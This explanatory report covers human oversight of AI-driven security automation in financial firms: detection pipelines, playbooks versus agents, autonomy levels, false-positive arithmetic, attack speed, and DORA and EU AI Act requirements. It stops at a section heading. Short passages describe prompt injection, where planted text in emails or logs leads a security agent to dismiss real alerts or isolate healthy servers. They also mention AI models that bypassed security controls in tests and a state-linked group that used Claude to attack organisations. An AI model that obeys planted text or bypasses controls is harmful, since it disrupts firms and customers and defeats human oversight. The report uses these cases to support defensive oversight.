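# Human oversight of AI-driven security automation in regulated financial firms

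## How security automation works in a financial firm

Security automation is software that detects signs of attack on a computer system and carries out some of the response. Banks, insurers, payment firms and brokers use it because attacks arrive at all hours and often move faster than staff can read log files. Human oversight covers how a firm decides what the software may do alone, which actions require a person, and who is accountable for the results. Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee financial firms, are also concerned with this oversight because a mistaken defensive action can stop payments, just as an attack can.

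### From a log entry to a response

Suppose an employee in an insurer's claims department opens an emailed invoice with malicious code hidden in it. The word processor on her laptop starts a second program, which contacts an internet server that nobody at the insurer has used before. The insurer's machines log the time, machine, user and action for each of these events. Each log entry means little on its own, and nearly all the others written that day record ordinary work.

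Laptops, servers, firewalls, mail systems and login services first send their logs to a log-analysis platform (security information and event management, or SIEM). The platform converts the entries to a common format and stores them so that staff can search all the logs together.

The platform then runs detection rules over the incoming logs. One rule might look for a word processor that starts a command-line program, followed within ten minutes by a connection to an unfamiliar address. Statistical detectors model normal activity for each user or machine and score departures from it. A separate tool, endpoint detection and response (EDR), runs a small program on the laptop itself to monitor which processes start and which files they access. It can match a pattern before the logs reach the platform. Either tool produces an alert, a notice that some activity may be an attack. An administrator's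 maintenance script can match the same rule as an attack, and an alert set off by such harmless activity is called a false positive.

Triage means sorting real alerts from false ones. An analyst checks whether the attachment matches known malware, what the employee's account can reach, and whether other machines have contacted the same server. The analyst then closes the alert, keeps watching, or treats it as an incident. Much of this work is looking things up, which a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) tool can do. The tool connects the firm's other security products and sends them commands by running playbooks, which are fixed, pre-written sequences of steps that start when set conditions are met.

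Containment is any action that limits an attack. For the claims laptop, the orchestration tool sends three commands. The endpoint tool cuts the laptop off from every connection except the one administrators use to manage it, the login service disables the employee's account, and the mail system removes copies of the invoice from her colleagues' inboxes.

In recovery, staff rebuild the laptop, reset the password, check that the intruder has left nothing behind and reconnect the machine. Recovering from a serious attack takes far more work. The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* (2026) reports that the UK regulators, in guidance open for comment until February 2027, expect firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch, without relying on backups that an attacker may have compromised. After a false positive, staff only have to undo the containment, but the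 employee has still lost a morning's work.

The actions open to such software range widely in their effect on the business. Roughly in ascending order, they include:

- adding a note to the ticket that tracks an alert;
- searching more logs, or looking up a suspicious file in a database of known malware;
- moving an email out of users' inboxes;
- blocking an internet address at the firewall;
- ending a user's session and forcing a new login;
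- disabling an account;
- isolating a laptop;
- isolating a server, along with every service that depends on it.

A bank's fraud filter has the same structure, though a different department usually runs it. The filter collects payment data (amount, payee, device, time of day) and scores each payment against rules or a statistical model. A high score produces an alert. A fraud analyst or the software then decides whether the payment looks genuine. Containment means holding the payment or freezing the account, and recovery means releasing the money and restoring access. A false positive here affects a customer, who may be standing at a till, but it raises the same questions about approval and responsibility.

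### Playbooks and agents

A playbook for the claims laptop might isolate the machine, disable the account and open a ticket if the endpoint tool rates an alert as high severity and the machine is a staff laptop. Anyone who can read the playbook can list every action and its conditions before the playbook ever runs, and a tester can try each branch. The playbook's errors are also foreseeable. It will isolate every laptop that meets the conditions, including the one with the maintenance script, and it will do nothing about an attack that its author did not anticipate.

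An agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through the tools it has been given. For example, it might use log search, the ticket system and the isolation command to investigate an alert and limit any damage. It uses the result of each step to choose the next. With the claims laptop, it might search for other machines that contacted the same server, find a file server among them and isolate that too, even though nobody wrote a rule linking the two. Firms want agents because they can follow an attack that fits no playbook.

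A drawback of AI agents is that nobody can predict exactly what they will do. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), contrasts them with older software. Many of the older rules-based and single-task systems, including those for fraud detection, behaved predictably once in use. The general-purpose models behind today's agents may give different answers to similar questions when the prompt, context or settings vary.

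A firm can still learn a good deal about an agent in advance. It can limit the agent's permissions, so that it knows what the agent cannot do. It can also run the agent on a large set of past alerts and count how often it takes each action. The counts give only frequencies for the version tested, and a supplier's update to the underlying model may shift them. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), a record of three meetings with regulated firms in late 2025, reports much the same view among practitioners. Several participants thought that traditional model validation, which rests on understanding how a model's inputs map to its outputs, would not remain adequate as agents spread. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

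In real products, the boundary between playbooks and agents is less clear. A playbook may start when a machine-learning score passes a threshold, so its steps are fixed but it is hard to predict when it will run. An agent may be allowed to act only by launching playbooks that staff have approved, so it chooses which playbook to run and when, but cannot invent a step. Mills notes that suppliers now apply the label "agentic" to older rules-based workflows with little autonomy, and suggests judging a system instead by whether it decides for itself how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to seek human input.

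### Where the person stands

Human control takes two main forms. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse its actions. These terms apply to each kind of action rather than to a whole product, so the same agent may write ticket notes unsupervised, isolate laptops with an analyst on the loop, and need approval before it acts on a server.

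Approval also depends on someone being available to give it. A timeout rule sets what the system does when nobody answers a request. If the rule is to do nothing, the system still can't act without human approval, but if the rule is to go ahead, it acts without approval whenever nobody responds in time.

Mills makes finer distinctions, with five levels of autonomy. Each level is named for the human's role, so the "consultant" at level 3 is the person the AI consults. The security examples in the table are illustrations, while the examples in the review come from retail finance.

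| Level | Human's role | Division of work | Example in a security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The AI is a tool that works on demand | An analyst asks for a summary of a log file |
| 2 | Collaborator | Human and AI plan and act together | Analyst and agent narrow down a search in turns |
| 3 | Consultant | The AI compares options and recommends; the human guides and decides | The agent recommends isolation; the analyst gives the command |
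| 4 | Approver | The AI prepares or starts actions; the human authorises key steps | The agent prepares the isolation and waits for approval |
| 5 | Observer | The AI acts continuously within limits set in advance; the human monitors outcomes | The agent isolates laptops; the analyst follows the results |

Level 4 corresponds to a human in the loop. Level 5 requires less oversight than having a human on the loop, because the review's example is a system that carries out approved actions and logs them to be checked later. An analyst who reads Sunday's log on Monday morning is an observer at Level 5, but cannot stop the actions the log records. A firm that describes its staff as "on the loop" therefore needs someone present while the system acts and a working stop control.

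Some movement up the scale looks likely, though the review does not predict that every use will reach level 5. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that keeping a human in the loop for every agent action was unlikely to be realistic, according to the Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

### Who runs the control and who checks it

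Financial firms commonly divide responsibility for a control among three groups, called the three lines. The first line runs the control. For security automation, this team writes the playbooks, configures the agent and answers its requests for approval. The second line, usually the risk and compliance functions, challenges the first line's decisions. It might ask why a rule isolates a machine at a particular score, and how many harmless laptops the rule cut off last quarter. The third line, internal audit, is independent of the other two and checks whether they met their responsibilities. An auditor might pick thirty past isolations and ask to see the approval for each.

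Security departments do not always fit the scheme neatly. The same department often writes the firm's security policy and operates the tools that enforce it, so the challenge has to come from elsewhere in the firm.

AI makes it harder for second-line functions to challenge decisions, because they have to understand the technology first. Participants in the Bank of England roundtables reported that these functions were still cautious about AI, which could delay its introduction. Participants disagreed about whether the level of caution was right. Suggested causes included a shortage of AI expertise and the wish to be able to demonstrate full compliance.

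### How far firms have gone

The main evidence for Britain is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the FCA and published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them were using AI. The figure was 75% in the previous edition (2024) and 58% in the 2022 edition.

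Only 105 firms completed the full survey, which held the detailed questions on agents. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to do so within a year. The answers on autonomy, as DIGIT gives them, fall away steeply:

- 80% used agents for decision support;
- 46% had systems that carry out actions within predefined rules;
- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions;
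- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time.

The shares overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent. The 2% share is about two of the 105 firms. The 46% share is harder to interpret because a system that acts within predefined rules may be closer to a playbook than to an agent as defined above.

These figures cover agents of every kind, most commonly those for office productivity and coding. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. The cyber security figures that DIGIT reports measure concern rather than use. When asked how likely large-scale exploitation of AI-related cyber threats is today, 57% of respondents rated the risk high or severe, and 80% did so for the next one to three years.

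HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026 and found that 90% were using frontier AI models for cyber defence or assessing such use. The 90% includes both firms already using the models and firms still assessing them, and it does not show how many would let an agent isolate a machine.

The British survey was voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon noted when the survey opened, and firms with an active AI programme may have been more likely to respond. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed after 2024, so the 75% and 86% figures are not directly comparable. It also warns that the results describe only the participating firms, not the whole sector. The biggest firms account for a large share of the AI systems counted. Lewis Silkin's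 *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that ten respondents accounted for 43% of the total.

With those cautions, the survey suggests that firms have found it easier to write rules for AI than to monitor it. DIGIT reports that 94% of full-survey respondents had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems. Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract for their most important third-party systems.

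### An invented case: the payment server

At 02:10 on a Sunday, a bank's security agent sends the on-call analyst a request to approve isolating a payment server, with a stated confidence of 60%. The analyst does not answer. The bank's timeout rule lets the agent proceed after five minutes, so it isolates the server at 02:15. Card payments stop for 75 minutes. A contractor's harmless backup job turns out to have caused the alert.

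## Why firms keep human approval, and what waiting costs

Requiring approval lets a person stop a mistaken action, but the delay also gives a real intruder more time. To weigh these effects, a firm needs to know how often its software is wrong, how much harm a wrong action does, and roughly how far an attacker can get while a request awaits an answer.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the detection tools at a bank produce 10,000 alerts a day, and 10 of them come from real attacks. An AI triage tool reads all 10,000 and flags the ones it classes as attacks. It catches 99% of the real attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts. The sum for one day is:

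- correct flags: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- wrong flags: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
- share of flags that are real: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 99.9) = 9%

So about 10 flags are right and 100 are wrong. If each flag concerned a different machine and the software isolated every one, the bank would cut off 100 healthy machines a day to contain 10 attacks. Only 1 in 1,000 alerts is a real attack, a share called the base rate, so wrongly flagging just 1% of the harmless alerts produces far more false flags than correct ones. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about attack detection long before the current AI tools, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

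Changing the inputs one at a time shows which of them matter.

| Real attacks per 10,000 alerts | Attacks caught | Harmless alerts wrongly flagged | Flags per day | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 110 | 9% |
| 10 | 100% | 1% | 110 | 9% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1% | 20 | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.01% | 11 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 198 | 50% |

Cutting wrong flags by 90% raises the share of flags that are real attacks from 9% to 50%, while catching every attack instead of 99% of them barely changes it. A bank therefore learns very little from a supplier's claim of "99% accuracy". The tool in the first row sorts 99% of alerts correctly, but a tool that never flagged anything would sort 99.9% correctly.

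The calculation describes the average flag, but a firm doesn't have to treat all flags alike. Most tools give each flag a score, so the bank could let the software act only on the highest-scoring flags, where the share of real attacks should be larger, and accept that it will miss some attacks.

A second check also helps a great deal. If a second reviewer had the same error rates as the tool, and made unrelated mistakes, about 10 real attacks and one false alarm would pass both checks. The second reviewer could be another model, but two models that read the same logs will tend to make the same mistakes. A person is most useful when she knows something that isn't in the logs.

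### How accurate AI triage is

The calculation needs two measured rates, the share of attacks that a tool catches and the share of harmless alerts that it wrongly flags. Researchers studying AI in defence have been slow to measure them. In *From Promise to Peril*, Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues (2025) found relatively little work on how well language models perform for defenders, compared with the work on attack. They add that most evaluations take place in controlled settings that lack the complexity of a live network. Their position paper measures no error rates, but it describes failures that matter for triage. A model may lose track of an attack whose traces are scattered among large volumes of harmless data. It may also invent an attack path that could not work, prompting staff to take unnecessary action.

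*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on a related task, investigating attacks. It simulated eight multi-step attacks in a Microsoft cloud environment and collected 57 tables of logs, which the agents had to query to answer 589 questions about what had happened. With 1 as a perfect score and partial credit for useful intermediate findings, the models averaged 0.249 and the best reached 0.368. Such scores go out of date quickly, as later that year Microsoft reported about 0.56 for GPT-5.

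*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tested models on multiple-choice questions that could have several right answers. A model scored only if it picked exactly the right set. Models correctly answered roughly 15% to 28% of questions about the recorded behaviour of malicious software and roughly 43% to 53% of questions about written threat reports.

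These results suggest that the models of 2025 were unreliable at investigation. They are weaker evidence about the tools a bank might buy now, because newer models are considerably stronger and commercial products add their own rules and data. Neither benchmark includes a stream of mostly harmless alerts, so neither provides a false-positive rate that a bank could use in the calculation.

A firm can measure the rate on its own past alerts, but it needs a large sample. When a tool makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a supplier's tool wrongly flags none of 300 harmless alerts, the true rate could still be 1%, and at that rate only 9% of the flags in the example would be real. Zero errors in 30,000 alerts would bring the upper limit down to 0.01%. Measuring how many attacks the tool misses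 is harder, because a firm has few real attacks to test it on and may never have noticed some of them.

### What a person can add

The backup job in the invented case shows that an error rate leaves out what employees know or can find out beyond the logs. A backup reads many files and copies them to another machine, often at night. An intruder stealing data does much the same, so the logs may look alike. An employee who knows that the contractor had work booked for the weekend can explain the activity at once, and someone who doesn't know can call the contractor.

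Part of this advantage would disappear if the bank gave the tool its calendar of planned work. But every bank has knowledge that never reaches such a calendar. A manager may have agreed by phone to move a job forward, or the payments team may know that a particular server must stay up on the last day of the month. Approval is worth much more when the reviewer has that knowledge or can get it quickly than when she sees only the tool's own summary. Reviewers also make errors, including accepting a recommendation because the machine made it.

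Another reason to keep human approval is that attackers can try to manipulate the agent. An agent has to read emails, file names and log entries, and an outsider can write some of that text. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in which a model does not keep its operator's instructions separate from the content it processes, so it may treat planted text as a command. The text might lead the agent to dismiss a real alert, or to isolate a healthy server and so interrupt the bank's service with its own defence. A reviewer has a chance of noticing the manipulation if they check the underlying evidence rather than only the agent's explanation, which the planted text may also have influenced.

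Agents have also gone beyond the tasks their developers set. LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns* reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, pointed to AI models that bypassed security controls during tests. Those tests involved AI developers, not a bank's defensive software, so they don't measure how often a security agent would fail. They do show why a firm should not rely on an agent to follow an instruction to ask first. The bank needs a technical control that blocks the isolation command until a person approves it.

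### Two cases in which protective software did the harm

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its endpoint detection tool, and Windows computers that received it crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could not start up to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

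In its root cause analysis, published that August, CrowdStrike traced the crash to a mismatch between the new detection content, which required a 21st input value, and the program on each machine, which supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's own checking software had passed the update.

Financial firms were among those worst hit. The insurer Parametrix modelled the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, and estimated them at $5.4 billion, of which banks bore about $1.15 billion. The London Stock Exchange could not publish company announcements on its website for part of the day, although trading continued.

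Human approval at the banks would probably not have prevented the outage by itself. An employee asked to approve the update would have seen a routine file from a trusted supplier, meant to detect a new method of attack, and would have had no obvious reason to refuse it. A trial on a few machines would have exposed the fault within minutes, so approval would have helped if the approver had waited for the result of one. Customers could already delay new versions of the Falcon program, but that setting did not cover this kind of content update. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive new content.

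This problem may become more common. The Cyprus Mail reported in July 2026 that the Bank of England expected better AI to require more frequent software updates at financial firms, and warned that the updates could themselves cause disruption.

Bank of America's automated fraud filter harmed its customers. During the pandemic, the bank ran prepaid debit cards on which several US states paid unemployment benefits. Criminals were exploiting the benefit schemes on a large scale, and many cardholders reported transactions they had not made. In autumn 2020, the bank began screening these reports with an automated filter. If a claim matched any of a simple set of flags, the bank denied it and froze the account, so a person who reported stolen money could lose access to the rest.

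In July 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) fined it $125 million. The CFPB found that the bank had used the filter instead of the reasonable investigation that the law requires when a customer reports an error, and it ordered the bank to compensate cardholders.

Here a human decision on each claim could have prevented much of the harm, provided the person had investigated. An employee could have compared the disputed withdrawal with the cardholder's usual spending, or called her, before freezing the account. This would have been slow and expensive with so many claims, and an employee who merely confirmed the filter's flags would have frozen the same accounts. The filter did not malfunction, and the bank had chosen to use it, so a general decision to let software act does not protect anyone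 if the software follows a bad rule.

### The argument from speed

Approval costs money even on a quiet day. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each of the 110 flags in the example, reviewing them takes more than 18 hours of work a day, and the bank has to staff nights and weekends. But the main objection to approval is that attackers may finish the attack before anyone answers the approval request.

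In a joint statement, the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury write that current frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyber security, and that they work faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost. The authorities therefore ask firms to consider "automated and AI-enabled defences to operate at comparable speed to AI-driven attacks". Infosecurity Magazine's *Bank of England, FCA and Treasury Raise Alarm Over Frontier AI* dates the statement to 15 May 2026.

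The strongest form of the argument against human approval is that it slows a defence from seconds to minutes or hours, while the attacker faces no such delay. Many attacks can also run at once, while a night shift has only a few analysts. An intruder who reaches the system that controls everyone's passwords can do far more damage than the loss of one server, so even a fairly high rate of false alarms might be worth accepting. In a 2026 note, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) likewise describes attack and defence at machine speed as outpacing human response.

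How fast attacks move depends on which part of an attack one measures. One measure is the time from the discovery of a software flaw to its use against firms. The Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, published "effective practices" on AI on 19 November 2026. In them, the regulators warned that attackers with advanced AI can exploit flaws within hours or days, where it used to take weeks or months, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). This gives firms a strong reason to shorten a patching process that takes weeks, but only a weak reason to remove a five-minute wait before isolating a server.

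The time after an intruder gets in matters more for containment. CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. For criminal groups, its annual threat reports give an average of 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest case took 51 seconds in 2024 and 27 seconds in 2025. CrowdStrike sells fast automated defence, so it has a commercial interest in these figures, and they cover only intrusions it observed.

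If the averages are taken at face value, an analyst who answers within five minutes can respond in time, but nobody could in the fastest cases. The analyst also gets only part of the interval, because the tool must detect the intruder before it can request approval. If detection takes 20 of the 29 minutes, the analyst has nine left.

There is some evidence that AI is shortening this interval further. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) describes recent live incidents in which AI agents, once inside, collected passwords and access keys from file stores and tried them on many systems in parallel. A&O Shearman says the time from first access to the attacker's goal can be far shorter than response plans assumed, but gives no figures.

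In November 2025, the AI developer Anthropic reported that a group it identified as Chinese state-sponsored had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including financial institutions, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, at a pace no human team could match. Like financial firms, these attackers still kept human approval for important steps. Human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting a target to attacking it.

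Laboratory tests show larger gains in speed, but their relevance to banks is harder to judge. The Insider's *Глава Банка Англии призвал финансовые организации готовиться к ИИ-атакам* describes a test, cited by the Bank of England in July 2026, in which GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how an unfamiliar program functioned, a task that would have taken a human specialist about 12 hours. Other models completed multi-stage attacks on small, undefended company networks. The Bank cautioned that such tests do not prove that AI can break into well-defended real systems unnoticed. The Cyprus Mail reported that the Bank was also unsure whether better AI would favour attackers or defenders.

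### What the UK authorities ask for

Neither UK publication tells firms to give up human approval. The authorities state that the May document sets no new expectations. They recommend automation for fixing software flaws, but add that firms should mitigate its operational risks. The November practices are not binding. The regulators published them alongside wider cyber guidance that is out for consultation, but LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow* notes that the AI material itself is not open for formal consultation.

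In the November text, the regulators encourage automatic patching where feasible, especially when it does not interrupt a service. But they also say, according to Financial News, that firms need to validate the output of advanced AI systems because it can vary. And they want human oversight that is "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes". An analyst cannot change the outcome if the request arrives after the attacker has left, or if the analyst has no authority to refuse it. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the FCA's September 2026 review of firms' experience similarly treats the controls around a model as part of what makes its output reliable.

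In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, also reported by Financial News, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risk over the next two years. In October 2026, the FCA received its second-highest monthly number of cyber incident reports in five years. These figures are a reason to invest in defence, but they do not show how quickly a firm must contain an incident.

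Acting quickly has its own risks when many firms depend on the same system. UK Finance, the industry's trade body, notes that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once. At a payment network or a large cloud supplier, a spreading attack or a mistaken decision to disconnect could therefore affect many banks.

### Approving a class of action in advance

Supporters of approval can reply that a person can make the decision before an attack. A firm can give its software standing authority, which is written permission from a named person to take a class of action without separate approval each time. For example, the head of security might approve the playbook that isolates staff laptops after a high-severity alert. The software can then act in seconds on a decision that a person had time to discuss with the people whose work it may interrupt.

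In the UK, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), through which the authorities and the industry work on resilience, published advice on frontier AI in mid-2026. According to Financial Institutions News (2026), CMORG advises firms to include support for rapid fixes in their risk appetite (the statement of how much risk the firm will accept), along with the trade-off between resilience and keeping services available. A&O Shearman recommends that firms settle in advance who may authorise containment that could interrupt an important service for longer than the firm's declared tolerance, and how quickly that person can decide outside office hours.

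Some officials have also moved towards this position. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that overall accountability matters more than a human in the loop. The Bank's Sarah Breeden had a similar doubt about humans approving every agent action.

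This reply means accepting, with the critics of approval, that for some actions nobody can decide in time, so the software will act before anyone looks at the particular alert. A harmless backup job will then go unrecognised unless someone has foreseen such jobs and written an exception for them. The person who signs also relies on an estimate of how often the software will be wrong, so the error rates discussed above matter more than they did when an analyst checked every flag.

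Isolating a laptop by mistake disrupts one employee's morning, while isolating a payment server by mistake may stop thousands of purchases. That difference remains even when an attack is fast, so critics' argument that approval takes too long is strongest for actions that are easy to undo. A firm can accept that argument for laptops and still require a person's approval for the payment server, but it then has to pay someone to answer approval requests at night.

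## Which laws and guidance require human control

The law mostly lets firms choose which security actions need a person's approval. Neither the EU's nor New York's cyber security rules for financial firms require a person's approval before software isolates a server. Stricter duties of human control apply when software makes a decision about a customer or an employee.

### How to establish what binds a tool

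One product may isolate servers, freeze customers' accounts and score employees for signs of data theft, and different rules apply to each use. So a firm needs to list what the tool does, whom each use affects and which countries are involved before it looks up the rules.

The type of automation matters mainly under the EU's AI Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, so a simple playbook normally falls outside the Act. The EU's rules on security and personal data apply to both playbooks and agents.

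These documents differ in legal force. If a firm breaks a binding law, such as an EU or New York state regulation, an authority can fine it or order it to change. Supervisory guidance describes how a supervisor expects firms to behave. Ignoring it is not an offence in itself, but an examiner may treat that as a sign of weak risk management. Voluntary frameworks are binding only when something else makes them so, such as a contract in which a supplier promises to follow one. Financial Stability Board reports are not binding on firms.

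A binding law's scope article defines which firms it covers, and its final articles set when each part starts to apply. EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the purpose of the articles. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

It also matters how current a source is, because a guide to the AI Act written in early 2026 will give the wrong date for its high-risk rules. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, publishes consolidated texts that merge later amendments into the original. These are easier to read, but only the text in the Official Journal is authentic. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks each addition in green and each deletion in red.

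### DORA allows automatic isolation

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a regulation adopted in 2022, has applied since January 2025. It covers twenty kinds of financial firm, from banks and insurers to crowdfunding platforms. It exempts some firms, including small and medium-sized insurance intermediaries, and sets shorter security rules for some of the smallest firms it covers. A financial firm is responsible for complying even when an outside supplier runs its security tools.

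Under Article 9(4)(b), the techniques a firm uses to manage its network "may include implementing automated mechanisms to isolate affected information assets" in a cyber-attack, so automatic isolation is optional. The article does require firms to design network connections that they can cut or divide instantaneously. A firm could meet that duty with software that acts alone or with a switch that an employee operates.

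Article 10, on detection, requires a firm to define the alert thresholds and criteria that start its incident response, and to have automatic alerts for the staff in charge of that response. It doesn't set figures for the thresholds or require those staff to read the alert before the response starts.

Article 11 of DORA requires firms to activate their containment plans "without delay", but also to limit damage and give priority to resuming their activities. Article 9 requires technology that prevents a loss of availability. A bank that isolated its payment servers on the slightest suspicion would contain attacks quickly but could struggle to show that it had met the other duties. DORA therefore discourages careless automation without requiring anyone to approve each action.

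Article 9(4)(e) could reasonably be read as making approval compulsory. It requires firms to record, test, assess and approve all changes to their ICT systems, including changes to security parameters. Isolating a server changes how the network handles it, so on a literal reading somebody should approve the isolation first.

Article 17 of the detailed technical standards that the European Union adopted under DORA requires a procedure for emergency changes, which firms may document, assess and approve after making them. So even if isolation counts as a change, approval can follow it. The firm must still carry out the later review, and the function that approves changes must be independent of the one that requests and makes them. The security team that runs an agent may therefore be unable to approve the agent's emergency changes itself.

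A bank usually plans changes to its security software's settings, such as lowering the score at which the software isolates servers or giving an agent a new command, so it has time to test and approve them beforehand. DORA's firmest requirement for approval therefore applies to the rules the software follows, and approving a rule is like a manager granting standing authority for a class of action.

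The standards also affect staffing. Article 23 requires firms to prioritise alerts so that they can manage incidents within their own resolution times, "both during and outside working hours". A firm that aims to deal with serious alerts within 15 minutes but has nobody on duty at night must hire someone, let software act or change its target. Firms must also consider how critical the affected services are when they set the criteria that trigger a response, so they should not automatically treat a payment server and a test machine the same way.

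### Whether the AI Act's oversight duty reaches security tools

Article 14 of the AI Act, a 2024 regulation, explicitly requires human oversight, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking), override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, a firm that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

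Neither article generally requires a person to approve each action, so a high-risk system can run with a human on the loop. Article 14 does require prior approval for one narrow use, remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. With limited exceptions, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This suggests that the EU's legislators chose not to require prior approval for other high-risk uses.

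Whether a security tool is high-risk depends mainly on whether its use is listed in Annex III. Annex I, the other route to high-risk status, covers products such as lifts and medical devices. The 2026 amendments changed Annex I but not the entries in Annex III.

#### Server isolation

The closest entry covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and utilities such as water and electricity. Recital 55 ties "critical digital infrastructure" to a list in another EU law that includes cloud services and data centres but puts banking under a separate heading, which weakens any argument that the entry covers a bank's payment system. Under the same recital, components meant solely for cyber security should not count as safety components.

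The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, also clarified the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. According to the recitals, automation or efficiency alone is not such a purpose. The definition also covers components whose failure endangers health, safety or property, so a component without a safety function can still qualify.

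There is a strong case that a tool that only isolates a bank's servers is not high-risk. The case is weaker for a data-centre operator's tool that also controls fire alarms, because its purpose is no longer solely cyber security.

#### Fraud detection

Annex III lists AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". A filter that detects stolen cards and freezes the affected accounts therefore falls outside this entry. The exception depends on the system's purpose, so a bank that also uses the filter's scores in lending decisions can't rely on the exception just because the product is labelled as fraud detection. The exception doesn't affect other laws, including data protection law.

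#### Employee monitoring

An insider-threat tool looks for signs that an employee is stealing data or that an intruder has taken over an employee's account. It might raise an alert when someone downloads ten times as many files as usual. DORA requires firms to devote enough resources to monitoring user activity, so a bank has a good legal reason to do some of this monitoring.

Annex III includes AI intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of people at work. A supplier could argue that its product protects data and evaluates accounts rather than employees. That argument is plausible for a tool that only detects stolen passwords, but much harder to defend for one that gives every employee a risk score and sends the highest scores to the personnel department. The work entry also has no exception for security, while the credit entry has one for fraud, which favours reading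 the work entry broadly.

Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. It never exempts a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of them such as their behaviour or reliability. Most tools that score individual employees profile them in this sense.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the intended purpose its supplier describes, but a bank can change the classification by using the product differently. For example, a bank might start using scores from a tool meant to find hijacked accounts to discipline staff. If that new purpose makes the system high-risk, Article 25 can make the bank its provider, which brings heavier duties. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

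Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers employees' emotions from biometric data at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A tool that claims to detect disgruntled employees from their faces or voices therefore needs legal scrutiny.

#### The amended dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation moved that date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include employee monitoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. The European Union gave late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as its main reasons for the delay.

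If a supplier lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only after its design changes significantly. This exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A bank that buys an insider-threat tool in 2027 could therefore use it after December without Article 14 applying. But security suppliers update their products constantly, and someone has to judge whether each update is a significant change. Relying on the exemption without a record of those updates would be risky.

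### When a block on a customer is a solely automated decision

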